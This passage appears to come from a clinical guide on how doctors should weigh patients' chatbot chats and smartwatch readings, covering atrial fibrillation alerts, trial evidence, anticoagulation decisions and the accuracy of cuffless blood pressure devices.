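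The results for laypeople apply more directly, because patients are laypeople reading AI explanations, although judging photographs of strangers' moles is simpler and less frightening than judging one's own chest pain. A watch alert is less persuasive than these explanations because it usually contains no argument, but a chatbot may add one if the patient pastes the alert into it.

Patients also tend to open with the device's verdict, and a doctor who has heard "my watch says I have AF" can't forget it while taking the history. It may still help to estimate how likely AF would be if the same person had come in with the same symptoms and no watch, and to write that estimate down before looking at the phone.

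### The risk of clinging to a first view

The obvious objection is that a doctor who has committed to a view will defend it and read the chat only to find fault. Good evidence supports this worry. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 family doctors in England to diagnose nine simulated patients. One group worked unaided, one saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and one saw a list only after giving a preliminary diagnosis. The unaided doctors were right in 63% of cases, and those who saw the list early were right in 69%. Those who saw it late were right in 65%, which was not reliably better than working unaided.

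The researchers suggest that doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and that these determine which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. If so, taking the history first keeps the machine's verdict from influencing it, but doesn't protect doctors from their own first impressions.

A more recent trial also gives some support to seeing the AI's opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the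 group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

Both trials, however, used high-quality advice. The lists in Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial always contained the correct diagnosis, and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians it was helping. If advice is nearly always good, it makes sense to see it early. But the advice a patient brings is of unknown quality and often rests on an incomplete account. Reading it ten minutes later does little harm if it is right, and taking the history first gives the doctor something to check it against if it is wrong.

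Doctors do sometimes revise their first answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some physicians answered before seeing the AI's opinion. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These physicians had to state whether they were revising or keeping each answer. The family doctors who got the list late could change their diagnosis but didn't have to reconsider it in this way. This difference may partly explain why late advice helped in one trial and not clearly in the other. It is why the order of work ends with a written decision to keep or change the estimate.

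The clinician should reconsider the estimate if the reading or chat contains a relevant fact that the history lacked, or if it suggests a serious illness that the clinician hadn't considered and can't rule out on the findings so far. This means going back to the patient with a question, an examination or a test rather than adopting the machine's answer.

Suppose a doctor has written "chest infection" for a woman with chest pain, and her chat mentions pulmonary embolism. If the doctor hadn't thought of a clot, the next step is to ask about a swollen leg, recent surgery and long periods of sitting, however poor the rest of the chat is. If the doctor had already considered a clot and ruled it out for good reason, the estimate doesn't change. The other half of the rule applies to the 30-year-old with the irregular-pulse alert. An ECG that her watch recorded during the episode would be a new fact,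 but a chatbot's remark that an irregular pulse can mean AF would not.

A doctor shouldn't reconsider the estimate just because the chatbot sounds confident or the patient insists, unless the patient is insisting on a symptom the doctor passed over. Similarly, a chatbot's advice to wait shouldn't lower the estimate unless it contains something the doctor didn't know.

No one has tested this proposed rule. It would probably take extra time, since chatbots can list alarming causes for almost any symptom, but perhaps not much. The early lists in Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial averaged 17 diagnoses each, and the doctors who read them didn't ask measurably more questions than the others.

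### Questions about a reading

Steven Steinhubl, a cardiologist and chief medical officer of a company that makes AI tools for detecting heart and lung disease, suggests starting with how the device captured the data. In Henry's *Here's how to make the most of patients' wearable data*, Steinhubl contrasts an ECG or oxygen reading from an Apple or Google device with one from a $30 device bought online. Brand is only a rough guide, so the clinician should also ask about the feature that took the reading.

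| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which device and which feature produced this? | The answer separates a cleared feature from a wellness function or a composite score. |
| How were you wearing it, and what were you doing? | A loose strap or a moving arm can spoil an optical reading. |
| What did you feel at the time? | Fainting or chest pain during the episode is a red flag. Feeling well doesn't rule out AF, which can cause no symptoms. |
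| Can I see the original tracing or measurement, with its time? | A doctor can check a tracing, but not a notification that one was abnormal. |
| What is normal for you? | A change can matter even when the number is within the usual range. |
| How long have you worn it, and how often has this happened? | False alarms accumulate over months of wear. |

Steinhubl gives the example of a resting heart rate of 80, which is within the normal clinical range of 60 to 100. For someone whose watch usually shows 64, that increase deserves an explanation, though the cause may be as ordinary as a cold or a bad night's sleep. He also advises asking whether a better test, such as a 24-hour cuff for blood pressure, could confirm the reading.

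### Questions about a chat

Four questions cover most of what a clinician needs to know about a chatbot conversation:

1. May I see the whole conversation?
2. What did you type, including anything you already suspected?
3. What did you leave out?
4. What have you already done because of it?

The whole conversation is more useful than a summary or a screenshot of the last answer because the answer depends on what the patient told the chatbot. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), the hospital physician Jordan Dale describes asking patients to walk him through the exchange. When a chatbot has suggested a different diagnosis from his, he has found that the patient forgot to give it a full list of medications. He has also asked whether a pain goes away with a particular movement, the kind of detail that clinicians routinely ask about and patients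 don't think to type.

Patients can't easily say what they left out, since they may not know what was relevant. The clinician can find the gaps by comparing the typed account with the history, which is another reason to take the history first. The comparison may also reveal a symptom that the patient typed but was too embarrassed to mention in the clinic, and under the rule above that symptom reopens the estimate. The patient's own theory matters too, because even a dismissive remark in the prompt can shift a chatbot's advice.

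Before opening the chat, the clinician should ask what the patient has already done. This question belongs with the medication history, where the clinician can ask whether the patient has recently started, stopped or changed anything, and why. If a patient stopped a blood thinner last week on a chatbot's advice, dealing with that is more urgent than deciding whether the chatbot was right.

Having the patient type the clinic's findings into the chat may not settle a disagreement. *Your Patient Already Asked ChatGPT*, a post on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, considers this for a man who was convinced he was having a heart attack despite reassuring tests, and warns that the reply might reassure him, hedge or raise new worries. Even a reassuring reply would prove little, because a chatbot that was given the doctor's opinion may just repeat it. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues'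 trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when it wasn't.

### Asking so that patients tell

These questions are useful only if patients disclose the chat or reading, and many expect disapproval. St Emlyn's recommends inviting disclosure early with a neutral question, such as "Have you looked anything up about this?" It also reports that discouraging patients from using online sources largely fails, while examining the information with them encourages them to voice concerns and keep asking questions. That research mostly concerned patients who had searched the web, but patients who bring chatbot advice or wearable readings have much the same fear of ridicule.

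The doctor can ask about a chat early in the history and still wait until later to read it. If the patient has one, the doctor can say something like, "I'd like to see that. First tell me in your own words what happened, so that I don't miss anything." This gives the patient a true reason for the delay and a promise that the doctor will look. The doctor has to keep that promise, because a patient who never gets to show the phone will probably conclude that the question was a formality.

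It may help to mention that many people check a watch or ask a chatbot before they come in, so that the behavior sounds ordinary. Asking about both by name is better than asking about "the internet", since some patients won't think of checking a watch as looking something up. No trial appears to have compared these wordings.

Clinicians should also ask whether a device or chatbot reassured the patient. If they ask only "Has a watch or an app worried you?", only alarmed patients are likely to answer. Adding "or made you feel it was safe to wait?" lets others mention the normal heart rate or comforting answer that kept them at home for three days. The length of that delay is part of the history and may change how urgent the case is.

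## Weighing an irregular heart rhythm alert

Researchers have tested atrial fibrillation (AF) alerts more thoroughly than most wearable readings, so clinicians can apply an approximate likelihood ratio to them. The ratio depends on which of the watch's two sensors produced the result and how many times the watch had already checked the patient's rhythm.

### How a watch finds AF

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating, and the pulse becomes irregular with no repeating pattern. Most watches screen for this with an optical sensor, which shines light into the skin and detects the small change in blood volume with each heartbeat. Software then checks whether the beats are evenly spaced.

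The sensor checks the pulse in the background at intervals, not continuously. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm from Apple's first large study. It analyzed one minute of the pulse every two hours. If that minute was irregular, it began checking every 15 minutes, and it notified the wearer once five of six samples were irregular. A single episode of AF would have to last about an hour and a quarter to trigger a notification, but a series of shorter episodes or extra heartbeats that aren't AF could also trigger one. The watch skips checks when the arm is moving or the strap is loose. Apple hasn't published the details of later versions.

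The second sensor records an ECG, and the wearer usually has to start it. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) explains that an electrode on the back of the watch touches the wrist while the wearer touches a second electrode on the case with a finger of the other hand. The watch then records for 30 to 40 seconds, which gives one of the twelve views in a hospital ECG. The software labels the tracing as AF, "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) or "inconclusive".

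"Inconclusive" means that the software couldn't classify the tracing. It is neither mild AF nor a normal result. Weak signals, extra beats and delays in the heart's electrical conduction all make an inconclusive result more likely. In a comparison of five devices that Stump and colleagues cite, the software left 17% to 26% of tracings unclassified, but cardiologists could read 95% of those tracings.

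A definite label can also be wrong. In a case shown by Stump and colleagues, a Samsung watch labeled a tracing from a person without symptoms as AF. A specialist read it as a normal rhythm with one extra beat, and the person avoided further tests and treatment.

When a patient reports that a watch "found AF", the clinician needs to know whether the watch sent a pulse notification or recorded an ECG, since only the ECG provides a tracing to check.

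### How accurate the watches are

*Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies with 17,379 patients, about 11% of whom had atrial fibrillation. Overall sensitivity was 95%, and specificity was 96% to 97%. The optical and ECG methods performed about equally well.

| Brand | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazfit | 99% | 99% |
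| Apple | 94% | 97% |
| Samsung | 97% | 96% |
| Withings | 89% | 95% |
| Seiko Epson | 98% | 91% |
| Garmin | 97% | 88% |
| Fitbit | 66% | 79% |

This table is a poor guide to which brand to trust. The Seiko Epson, Garmin and Fitbit figures each come from one study. Among the brands with enough data to compare, the differences were no longer significant once Barrera and colleagues adjusted for study size. Fitbit's low figures may reflect the study as much as the brand. They come from the same five-device comparison that found so many inconclusive tracings, and no device in it had a sensitivity above 85%.

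The pooled figures are probably optimistic. Some of the studies enrolled only people already known to have AF, and a statistical check suggested that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers treat unreadable tracings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a study of the Apple Watch in patients awaiting an electric shock to restore normal rhythm. Sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity 100% when patients could repeat an inconclusive recording. When the researchers counted unreadable tracings as errors, the figures fell to 66.2% and 73.4%.

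*From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate meta-analysis of watch ECGs that found 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The paper warns against applying even those figures directly to ordinary users, because results varied so much between studies.

### Why the same alert means different things

Suppose 100,000 people each take one test with a watch that has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, as the pooled studies suggest. Perhaps 0.5% of people in a fairly young group have AF, compared with 11% in a group like the patients in the meta-analysis.

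| | 0.5% have AF | 11% have AF |
|---|---|---|
| People with AF | 500 | 11,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 475 | 10,450 |
| People without AF | 99,500 | 89,000 |
| Flagged wrongly | 2,985 | 2,670 |
| Share of flagged people who have AF | 14% | 80% |

The number of false alarms is similar in the two groups, but the predictive value differs because the second group has 22 times as many people with AF.

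The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.95 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, which is high for a medical test. If the healthy 30-year-old woman with the overnight alert had a 1 in 1,000 chance of AF beforehand, the alert raises it to only about 3%. For an older patient with palpitations and a 20% chance beforehand, the same alert raises it to 89%.

Barrera and colleagues also report a pooled positive predictive value of 93%. Clinicians shouldn't quote that figure to patients, because in several of the studies about half the participants had AF.

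*Evidence Gaps and Lessons in the Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Martín-Luján, 2025) reports on a small primary care study of 149 high-risk people aged 65 to 85 who checked their pulse with a phone app for 14 days. The app flagged 18 of them. During follow-up, 13 of the 149 were newly diagnosed with AF, most of them presumably among the 18 flagged.

### What repeated checks do to these figures

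The calculation above assumes one test per person, but a home device may perform hundreds, and the false alarms add up.

The Omron Heart Study shows how large this effect can be. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,820 people in Japan aged 60 or over who were taking medication for high blood pressure and had no known AF. Researchers asked them to take two measurements every morning and two every evening for three months, using a home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG. The monitor displayed "possible AF" at least once to 1,700 of them, or 45%. Cardiologists reviewed the flagged tracings and confirmed AF in 220 people, only 13% of those alerted.

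About 6% of the whole group had confirmed AF. At that prevalence, about 66% of positive results from a single test with the pooled accuracy would have been correct.

The monitor could be very accurate on each recording and still produce this result. Four recordings a day for three months come to about 360. If each had an independent 0.15% chance of a false alarm, 42% of people without AF would get at least one. The actual figure was 41%. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't estimate the monitor's accuracy, because false alarms probably cluster in people with frequent extra beats. Also, some of the tracings that the cardiologists didn't confirm were unreadable and may have been recorded during AF.

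A clinician should ask how many recordings the patient has made in total. One "possible AF" label among 300 normal recordings is much weaker evidence than the same label on the only recording a patient made, during palpitations. Labels on several consecutive days are more convincing than a single label, though frequent extra beats could also cause them.

A watch sends a background notification only after it detects several irregular samples close together, which screens out many isolated errors. In the Apple Heart Study, only 0.5% of participants received a notification over about four months. Even if every notification had been false, the specificity over that period would have been about 99.5%. The 14% in the worked example is therefore too low for this kind of notification. It is closer to what a clinician should expect when a young, healthy person records a single ECG and the software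 calls it AF.

### The Apple and Fitbit heart studies

The best-known evidence on background notifications comes from two very large manufacturer-sponsored studies, Apple's (published in 2019) and Fitbit's (published in 2022). Both recruited people who already owned a device and sent those who received a notification an ECG patch to wear on the chest for a week.

| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
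|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Typical age | 41 (mean) | 47 (median) |
| Received a notification | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Received one, among those 65 and over | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Returned a patch, among those notified | 21% | 22% |
| Had AF on the patch | About a third | About a third |
| Notification matched AF on a simultaneous ECG | 84% | 98% |

Most of these figures are from Johnson and colleagues, and those in the last row are from *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*. The last two rows measure different things. AF often comes and goes, so a person whose watch was right may have had a normal rhythm by the time the patch arrived. The "about a third" therefore likely understates how often the first notification was correct. The 84% and 98% come from people who received another notification while wearing the patch. That group favors people with frequent AF, so these figures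 probably overstate the first notification's accuracy.

The two studies also lost nearly four-fifths of the people they most needed to follow. According to Stump and colleagues, the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity or specificity because people who received no notification had no ECG for comparison. Few participants were old enough to be at much risk of stroke.

### Watches in older people at risk of stroke

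*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the results of the EQUAL trial, which studied people for whom finding AF matters most. The researchers recruited 437 patients aged 65 or over with raised stroke risk and no history of AF at two Dutch hospitals, and randomly assigned them to six months with an Apple Watch or to usual care. Those with a watch wore it for at least 12 hours a day and recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or received a notification. Two trained nurses reviewed the tracings within 24 hours and took suspected arrhythmias to a cardiologist.

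Doctors diagnosed AF in 21 of the 219 patients with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of the 218 without one (2.3%). The difference was 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7), so about 14 people had to wear a watch for six months to get one extra diagnosis. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, 57% of the episodes in the watch group caused no symptoms, whereas every patient diagnosed under usual care had symptoms.

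Even in this group, many of the watch's labels were wrong. The software labeled at least one tracing as AF in 37 patients, and the reviewers confirmed the diagnosis in 20 (54%). The calculation for a single test would have predicted about 77%. Repeated testing probably explains part of the gap, since patients sent in a median of 21 tracings each.

For an older patient at raised risk, a watch's AF label has about an even chance of being right before a doctor reads the tracing. That justifies reading the tracing the same day, but not prescribing anything beforehand. EQUAL was too small to show whether the extra diagnoses prevented strokes, with two major cardiovascular events in each group.

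### When the watch stays silent

A patient may also say that the watch has never found anything. How reassuring this is depends on how long any AF episodes lasted and whether the patient was wearing the watch during them.

*Real-time smartphone alerts during atrial fibrillation episodes* (Briosa E Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) reports the SMART-ALERT study, which compared wearables with monitors implanted under the skin that record the rhythm continuously. Twenty-three participants wore an Apple Watch, which notified them of only 76 of the 389 AF episodes that lasted more than 30 minutes (19.5%). A smart ring found 15%. The researchers attribute 24.6% of the Apple Watch's missed episodes to participants not wearing it. The algorithm probably accounts for many of the other misses, because a 40-minute episode can easily begin and end between two checks.

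A simulation in a different group had more favorable results. In *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation*, Aguilar, Macle and colleagues (2025) used nine months of data from the implanted monitors of 346 people who had undergone ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue responsible for AF. They calculated which patients a watch would have identified if worn from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. Apple's notification algorithm would have identified 71% of those whose arrhythmia had returned, and Fitbit's 64%. The patients Apple's algorithm missed had spent a median of 0.004% of the time in AF, or about 16 minutes in nine months.

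The two results are compatible because SMART-ALERT counted episodes and the simulation counted patients. A watch that misses four in five episodes may still notify someone who has dozens. The simulation assumed that the watch read every sample correctly, so a watch in everyday use would do worse, particularly on active people. When Aguilar and colleagues assumed that movement spoiled three-quarters of the checks, the sensitivity of Apple's algorithm fell to 52%.

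If a patient wears the watch most of the day and gets no alerts, long or frequent AF is less likely. The lack of alerts is little evidence against occasional short episodes, and almost none against any AF if the watch is usually on a charger during the day. Some watches also have the notification feature switched off, so the settings are worth checking.

Clinicians should be most careful with patients who have had a stroke, because finding AF could change their treatment. Johnson and colleagues put the prevalence of AF in stroke patients at 15% to 24%. If a patient's probability of AF is 20%, and the watch would detect AF 71% of the time, as in the simulation, with almost no false alarms, then getting no alert lowers that probability to about 7%. This is still too high to justify cancelling the heart monitoring that stroke patients normally receive.

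Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, describes Find-AF 2 Watch, a pilot trial that compared an Apple Watch and another wrist device with implanted monitors in stroke patients. Detection of atrial fibrillation (AF) depended on how long the episode lasted and how long the patient wore the device, and people who charged their device less often had more of their AF detected. The researchers concluded that wearables can complement other monitoring after a stroke.

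### A normal tracing does not rule out a heart attack

A patient with chest pain may record an ECG, see "sinus rhythm" and decide to stay at home. This is dangerous because the label describes only the rhythm, and most people having a heart attack are in sinus rhythm.

A heart attack occurs when a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. The damage can shift the ECG segment between the main spike and the wave that follows it, but often only in the views that face the affected part. A watch on the wrist records a single view and can miss shifts that appear only in others. Stump and colleagues say that one such tracing is rarely enough to diagnose a heart attack, and that no wearable has built-in software to interpret these shifts.

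Researchers have obtained nine of the twelve standard ECG views by moving an Apple Watch to different parts of the body, with results close to those of a hospital ECG. Stump and colleagues suggest that this could help on a flight or in the mountains, but doubt that many people could manage it in an emergency. Elsewhere, it would only delay care. A patient with chest pain that could come from the heart needs a 12-lead ECG and blood tests, whatever the watch recorded.

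### Reading the tracing and confirming AF

If the patient has an ECG from the watch, the first step is to read the tracing itself. Stump and colleagues report that the 2023 American guideline, like the European one, accepts a wearable's tracing as enough for a diagnosis if a physician has reviewed it. They add that a pulse notification alone is not a diagnosis and shouldn't be the only reason to start an anticoagulant.

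A clear tracing can settle whether a patient has atrial fibrillation (AF), but only if the person reading it is competent. In the study by Avidan and colleagues, primary care physicians missed AF in about a quarter of the tracings that showed it. A doctor who is unsure should send the original recording file, not a photograph of the label the watch gave it, to someone who reads heart rhythms regularly. Some hospitals and companies offer this service.

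If there is no tracing, or nobody can read it, the patient needs a 12-lead ECG. It is quick and cheap, and it confirms the diagnosis if the patient is in AF at the time. A normal result does not rule out AF, because the episode may have ended hours or weeks earlier. If the watch can record an ECG, the clinician can ask the patient to take one at the next notification or bout of palpitations.

Longer monitoring is the next option, and its length matters. Johnson and colleagues report that 24 to 48 hours of monitoring finds fewer than half of the intermittent AF cases seen in clinics. If the probability of AF after the alert is 50% and a one-day recorder would find 40% of cases, a clean recording lowers the probability only to about 38%. In the simulation by Aguilar and colleagues, three one-day recordings over a year found 16% of patients whose arrhythmia had returned, and three 14-day recordings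 found 65%. A clinician who declares an alert false after one clean day of monitoring may well be wrong.

But no health system could offer everyone long monitoring. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a week of ECG recording for every smartwatch user who receives a notification would produce 31 million days of recordings worldwide. They question whether low-risk people should use monitors that stroke patients need more. They suggest, among other things, reserving long monitoring for people at high risk of stroke or heart failure and having AI software read the recordings first. In a study they cite, such software was 14 times less likely than technicians to miss an important arrhythmia, but it raised more false alarms.

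It makes sense, then, to base the amount of monitoring on how the result could change the patient's care. For the 30-year-old woman, a careful history, an examination and a 12-lead ECG are a reasonable start. If they are normal, she can record an ECG if the alert returns, and have longer monitoring if she develops symptoms or the alerts persist. For a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure, a normal 12-lead ECG should lead directly to a week or two of monitoring, because a positive result could change his treatment. No trial has compared this approach with monitoring everyone.

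### The people who never come in

Many people who receive an alert don't seek care. In the Omron Heart Study, 399 of the 1,700 people alerted (23.5%) said they had visited a clinic or hospital because of it within three months. Of these, 289 had further tests. Only 35 had a diagnosis of AF by then, and 18 had started an anticoagulant. Among the 175 who gave a usable date, the median delay before the visit was 28 days.

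Staying at home was a reasonable choice for many of them, since 87% of those alerted had no confirmed AF. More seriously, people with AF stayed at home too. Kakei and colleagues calculate that 105 of the 220 people with confirmed AF still had no diagnosis from their own doctors after 12 months. The study didn't tell participants what the cardiologists had found, so they had only the monitor's message to guide them. The figure of 105 is uncertain because it relies on participants' own reports and a fifth of the 220 didn't return the final questionnaire.

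People without palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of seeking care, but having no symptoms is weak evidence against AF, as the EQUAL trial shows. Clinicians can catch some of these unreported alerts by asking older patients whether a device has ever shown a heart rhythm warning, including one they ignored months ago.

### Stroke risk and the decision on anticoagulants

Once a doctor has confirmed AF, they estimate the patient's risk of stroke, usually with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. The score adds points for age, female sex, high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, artery disease and a previous stroke. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, doctors typically recommend anticoagulants when the estimated risk of stroke reaches 2% a year, which corresponds to a score of at least 2 in men and 3 in women.

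The 30-year-old woman scores 1, for her sex alone. Even if her AF were real, she wouldn't need an anticoagulant on this basis, though she might need treatment for symptoms or tests to look for a cause. A 70-year-old man with high blood pressure scores 2 and reaches the threshold. Before prescribing, his doctor also has to consider his risk of bleeding, which depends partly on earlier bleeds, kidney function and other medications.

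Doctors developed this approach mainly for AF found in the ordinary way, often because the patient had symptoms. They disagree about whether it also suits brief, silent AF that only a device would detect.

EBSCO's editors favor treatment. They argue that overdiagnosis means finding a condition that would never have harmed the patient, as with some slow-growing prostate cancers, whereas atrial fibrillation (AF) carries a risk of stroke every year, so each year of earlier treatment offers a benefit. This argument is sound if AF found by a watch is as dangerous as AF found in a clinic, but that is disputed, because a person who has had two silent episodes in six months may have a much lower risk than someone who is in AF every day.

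Trials of screening and treatment for atrial fibrillation (AF) have had mixed results. In the Swedish STROKESTOP trial, 75- and 76-year-olds recorded a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. Johnson and colleagues report that this screening found AF in 3% of participants and reduced the combined number of strokes, other clots, serious bleeds and deaths. In the LOOP trial, implanted heart monitors found much more AF than usual care did, but Barrera and colleagues note that monitoring did not significantly reduce strokes or other clots. They also cite evidence that anticoagulants for silent, device-found AF reduce strokes but increase bleeding, and caution that this may not apply to people with very little AF.

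Part of the explanation may be that the methods find different kinds of AF. An implanted monitor can record episodes lasting minutes, many of which may be harmless. Two weeks of brief handheld recordings are more likely to catch people who are in AF much of the time. A watch's background notification is probably closer to the handheld recordings, since it generally requires a longer episode. A 30-second ECG that a patient happens to record during a short episode could come from either kind of AF. This makes it plausible that AF found by a watch is worth treating in high-risk patients, but it can't replace a trial.

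According to Stump and colleagues, no published trial has shown that smartwatch monitoring prevents strokes. Uhe makes the same point about intensive monitoring after a stroke. The Heartline study of more than 34,000 older adults should provide better evidence on the Apple Watch, but it was still unpublished when Stump and colleagues wrote in October 2026. Another trial, REACT-AF, is comparing continuous anticoagulants with a 30-day course after each episode that a watch detects. The 30-day strategy depends on the watch detecting the episodes, so the SMART-ALERT results are a serious concern for it.

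Guidelines differ on whether doctors should screen for AF. TCTMD reports that the European guideline recommends screening people aged 75 or over and those aged 65 or over with another risk factor, but doesn't specify how. The US Preventive Services Task Force doesn't support widespread screening. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 might benefit most from screening, because they have a lower risk of bleeding than older people and more years to lose to a disabling stroke.

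Until there is better evidence, the length and number of episodes can help the doctor decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant. If a patient above the treatment threshold has long or repeated episodes on confirmed tracings, the case for an anticoagulant is strong. If the only finding is one short episode, the doctor can explain that the benefit is uncertain, arrange longer monitoring to measure how much AF there is, and decide with the patient. Someone below the threshold can usually go without an anticoagulant for now, but the doctor should recalculate the score when the patient turns 65 or develops a condition that adds a point.

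## Weighing blood pressure, oxygen, sleep and wellness scores

A watch that detects an irregular heart rhythm can often record a tracing for a doctor to check, but estimates of blood pressure or "deep sleep" come with no comparable record. The clinician has to know what the sensor detected, how much the software inferred from it, and which reference test can show whether the estimate is right.

In *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*, Berg interviews the internist Aliasgar Chittalia, who distinguishes heart rate, a fairly direct measurement, from stress scores, calories burned and sleep quality, which algorithms estimate. Watches usually estimate blood pressure too, although the reading looks like a measurement.

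### Blood pressure without a cuff

An ordinary blood pressure cuff squeezes an artery and detects how the artery responds as the cuff deflates. Most cuffless watches, rings and bracelets instead record the pulse with an optical sensor, and software estimates the pressure from the shape of the pulse wave or the time the wave takes to travel from the heart. Higher pressure makes arteries stiffer, so the wave travels faster. But age and medication also affect the arteries, so the same wave can correspond to different pressures.

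Most cuffless devices need calibration. The wearer enters a reading from an ordinary cuff, and the device estimates changes from that value. According to an American Heart Association statement summarized in *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025), accuracy depends on the cuff, how well the wearer used it and how often they recalibrate. Movement, posture and sensor position also affect the result, yet most validation takes place immediately after calibration, with people keeping still. A reading of 128/78 may largely repeat the 126/78 that the patient entered three weeks ago.

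A wearable's average blood pressure error can be small even when individual readings are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension* (Eltayeb, Ahmed and Gupta, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the average difference from a reference device was 3.4 mmHg for systolic pressure, the upper number. The meta-analysis didn't report how widely the readings scattered. One study of a wrist device found a mean difference of only 0.5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 7.75. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one reading in 20 would be wrong by more than 15 mmHg. An error of 15 mmHg could make a healthy 118 read as 133.

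A later study compared the same device with home and 24-hour cuffs and found systematic failures at night and in tracking the effect of medication. A doctor who raises a dose because the device shows no improvement could overtreat a patient whose pressure has already fallen.

Cuffless readings can also be poor at distinguishing people with high blood pressure (hypertension) from those without it. *Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy* (2022) compared a smartwatch with a cuff that patients wore during the day. At a threshold of 135/85, the watch had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 41%, so the likelihood ratio for a high reading is 0.83 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.4. If a patient's probability of hypertension is 30%, a high reading raises it to only 38%. Raising the watch's diastolic threshold (the lower number) to about 90 increased specificity for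 diastolic hypertension from 52% to 89%, which suggests that this watch read diastolic pressure too high. Doctors can't adjust the threshold this way for a wristband whose errors nobody has published, though newer devices may be more accurate.

Some watches do contain a cuff. The Huawei Watch D has a small inflatable air chamber in its strap. *Comparison of blood pressure measurements between the Huawei Watch D smartwatch application* (Velázquez Saornil, Frutos Llanes and colleagues, 2025) compared the watch with an upper-arm monitor in 100 patients with hypertension and 100 people without it. In the patients, average systolic readings from the two devices were within 2 mmHg of each other. Agreement was poor in the other group, whose average age was 21, but the upper-arm monitor's own repeated readings were inconsistent in that group, so the study can't show that the watch was at fault.

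Clinicians may therefore want to ask whether the strap inflates. If it does, the reading deserves more weight, provided the patient sat still with the wrist at heart level. Holding the wrist 10 cm too low adds roughly 8 mmHg.

The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 US guideline, says to avoid relying on cuffless blood pressure devices, including smartwatches, until they are more precise and reliable. A European scientific statement, *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Parati, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026), also doesn't recommend them for clinical decisions. Cohen and Brady advise checking a device's validation even if the FDA has cleared it. According to *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, no cuffless consumer device had, as of 2026, completed validation under all the applicable protocols in diverse populations, including pregnant women,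 older people and people with AF.

There is also no agreed threshold for these readings, as *Continuous assessment and research on enhanced blood pressure control* points out. A device that takes readings during exercise and sleep produces a different average from a cuff used twice a day at rest, so even if every reading were accurate, a doctor couldn't compare that average directly with 130/80. A high cuffless reading is a reason to measure the pressure properly, but any measurement that is due is still needed when the cuffless reading is normal.

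### Apple's hypertension notification

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notification in September 2025. It gives no blood pressure reading and needs no calibration. The watch records 60 seconds of the optical pulse signal about every two hours and uses only recordings made while the wearer was awake and sitting still (Apple, 2025). Software scores each recording for signs of hypertension, averages the scores over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average passes a threshold. Apple chose the threshold to keep false alarms low, so the feature misses more cases.

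To validate it, Apple enrolled people with no diagnosis of hypertension. Participants wore the watch and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days with an upper-arm cuff. The results for the 1,863 people with usable data were as follows.

| Average home blood pressure | People | Received an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120/80) | 970 | 46 (5%) |
| Elevated (upper number 120–129, lower number below 80) | 308 | 53 (17%) |
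| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134 or 80–84) | 304 | 90 (30%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension (at least 135 or at least 85) | 281 | 151 (54%) |

The feature alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It sent no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. More than half of the 99 false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may benefit from advice anyway. The missed cases are more worrying, because 130 people with stage 2 hypertension received no alert.

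Apple excluded another 366 participants, who had too little data or had seriously departed from the protocol. In everyday use, someone who rarely wears the watch may get no alert because it has collected too little data.

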